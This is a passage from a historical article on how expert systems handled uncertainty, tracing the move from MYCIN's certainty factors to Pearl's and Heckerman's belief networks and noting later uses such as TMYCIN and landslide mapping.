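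The theory also rested on a combining rule for which Shafer acknowledged he had "no conclusive a priori argument." Because that rule reproduces MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence, it counts the same symptom twice if a builder enters "chills" and "shivering" as separate findings.

### INTERNIST-1's scores

INTERNIST-1 covered about 600 diseases, far more than MYCIN. It scored each disease using physicians' ratings of how strongly each finding suggested it, called evoking strengths, and separate ratings of how often the disease produced each finding. It compared scores only within groups of mutually exclusive diagnoses, so it did not treat a patient's second disease as an alternative to the first.

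That grouping dealt with a limitation of simple Bayes, which assumes that each patient has only one disease. But the evoking strengths were levels of belief, so adding them up was unsound.

A program can combine likelihood ratios by adding their logarithms. In the fever example, the ratios of 4 and 3 have base-2 logarithms of 2 and 1.58, which add up to 3.58, the logarithm of the combined ratio of 12. Horvitz and Heckerman cite a Glasgow program for diagnosing dyspepsia, which David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones described in 1984, as one of the few that scored evidence this way. A program could therefore use one number per finding and simple arithmetic, with a sound basis in probability. Like a program that used certainty factors, it still had to assume conditional independence.

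### The workshops and Pearl's book

In 1985 researchers held the first of a series of annual workshops on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. Heckerman presented the likelihood-ratio interpretation of certainty factors there, and Wise and Henrion proposed their experiments for comparing the formulas with probability. At the workshops, Zadeh argued that probability could not properly express rules containing words such as "usually" and "most", while Cheeseman defended probability against fuzzy logic.

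Later workshops produced much of the evidence against certainty factors. Heckerman and Horvitz challenged the modularity of rules in 1986, the same year as Wise's experiments on the combining functions. The comparison of methods for diagnosing lymph nodes followed in 1988. Adams had criticised the model in 1976, but in *Mathematical Biosciences*, a journal that few builders of expert systems would have read regularly. By the late 1980s, supporters of each method had to answer the others at a regular meeting.

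Judea Pearl published a first version of his algorithm, for tree-shaped networks, in 1982 and later extended it. His 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, combined the algorithm with a general account of belief networks. It also explained why uncertain rules fail when a program applies them separately, so readers had both a criticism of the rules and a replacement for them. Cheeseman's 1985 defence of probability had offered no comparable way to record which findings depended on one another.

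Shortliffe took longer to persuade. In the foreword to Heckerman's 1991 book, he wrote that Heckerman had been the first person in their laboratory to question the assumptions behind methods such as certainty factors. Heckerman questioned the group's belief that probability was impractical, which it had kept even after Shortliffe listed many of the certainty factor model's faults in January 1976.

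Pathfinder changed Shortliffe's mind about probability. He wrote that nobody in the 1970s would have tried to use probability for a system that large. By 1991, other developers had applied one of Heckerman's techniques, grouping hypotheses to reduce the number of estimates, to jet engines and electricity-generating gas turbines.

In 1992 Heckerman and Shortliffe published *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. Shortliffe had helped invent certainty factors, but the paper set out their theoretical and practical limitations and recommended belief networks instead. It made moderate claims for belief networks, which its abstract describes as overcoming "many of the limitations" of the older model and as a "promising approach" to building expert systems.

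### Why the change came when it did

Criticism alone cannot explain when researchers returned to probability. Adams showed in 1976 that the combining rules depended on implausible assumptions, and the Stanford group reprinted the critique in their own book. Yet in 1989 van der Gaag still described the model as widely used in spite of "severe criticism from theoreticians". A developer who accepted Adams's argument in 1976 had no obvious alternative, because simple Bayes also assumed independence and a complete set of probabilities was impractical to obtain.

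The criticisms of the 1980s were more damaging because they compared certainty factors with probability. After Heckerman's likelihood-ratio interpretation, users of certainty factors could no longer claim that their method avoided assuming conditional independence, the main assumption people criticised in simple Bayes.

New algorithms fit the timing of the return to probability better, since the main ones appeared between 1982 and 1988. But fast calculation would not have been enough for Pathfinder, because Heckerman and Nathwani could build its network only by comparing diseases in pairs. The objections to probability in the 1970s concerned the expert's time as much as the computer's, so researchers needed better ways to collect probabilities as well as to calculate with them.

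The expert-system industry declined too late to have started the return to probability. The first workshop took place while companies were still releasing new shells. The main arguments against certainty factors were already circulating when the market for the specialised workstations that ran many larger systems collapsed in about 1987. The decline probably did reduce the number of new systems that used certainty factors, and so the number of people with a reason to defend them.

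Not all the companies turned to probability either. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), a transcript of a meeting where industry pioneers looked back, lists the expert-system tool ART and the later CBR Express among the products of the firm Inference. CBR Express searched past cases for ones that resembled the user's problem.

Researchers returned to probability sooner than developers did. At about the time of the 1992 paper, Heckerman's encyclopedia article still called certainty factors "the standard approach to uncertainty management in rule-based systems". Researchers wanted a method that would remain correct in large and unfamiliar problems. The owner of a working system with a few hundred rules had little to gain from rebuilding it as a belief network, which would have required new judgements from the expert about every variable.

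### Present use

Certainty factors survive in some small rule-based tools. Novak's *TMYCIN Expert System Tool* describes one such tool, TMYCIN ("Tiny EMYCIN"), a University of Texas at Austin program that reproduces EMYCIN's most commonly used features in a simpler form.

Geologists also still use the method to map landslide risk. They have the frequency data that MYCIN's designers lacked and do not depend on expert opinion. Combining the factors still requires care, because steep slopes, thin soil and certain kinds of rock often occur together, and the formula treats each as separate evidence.
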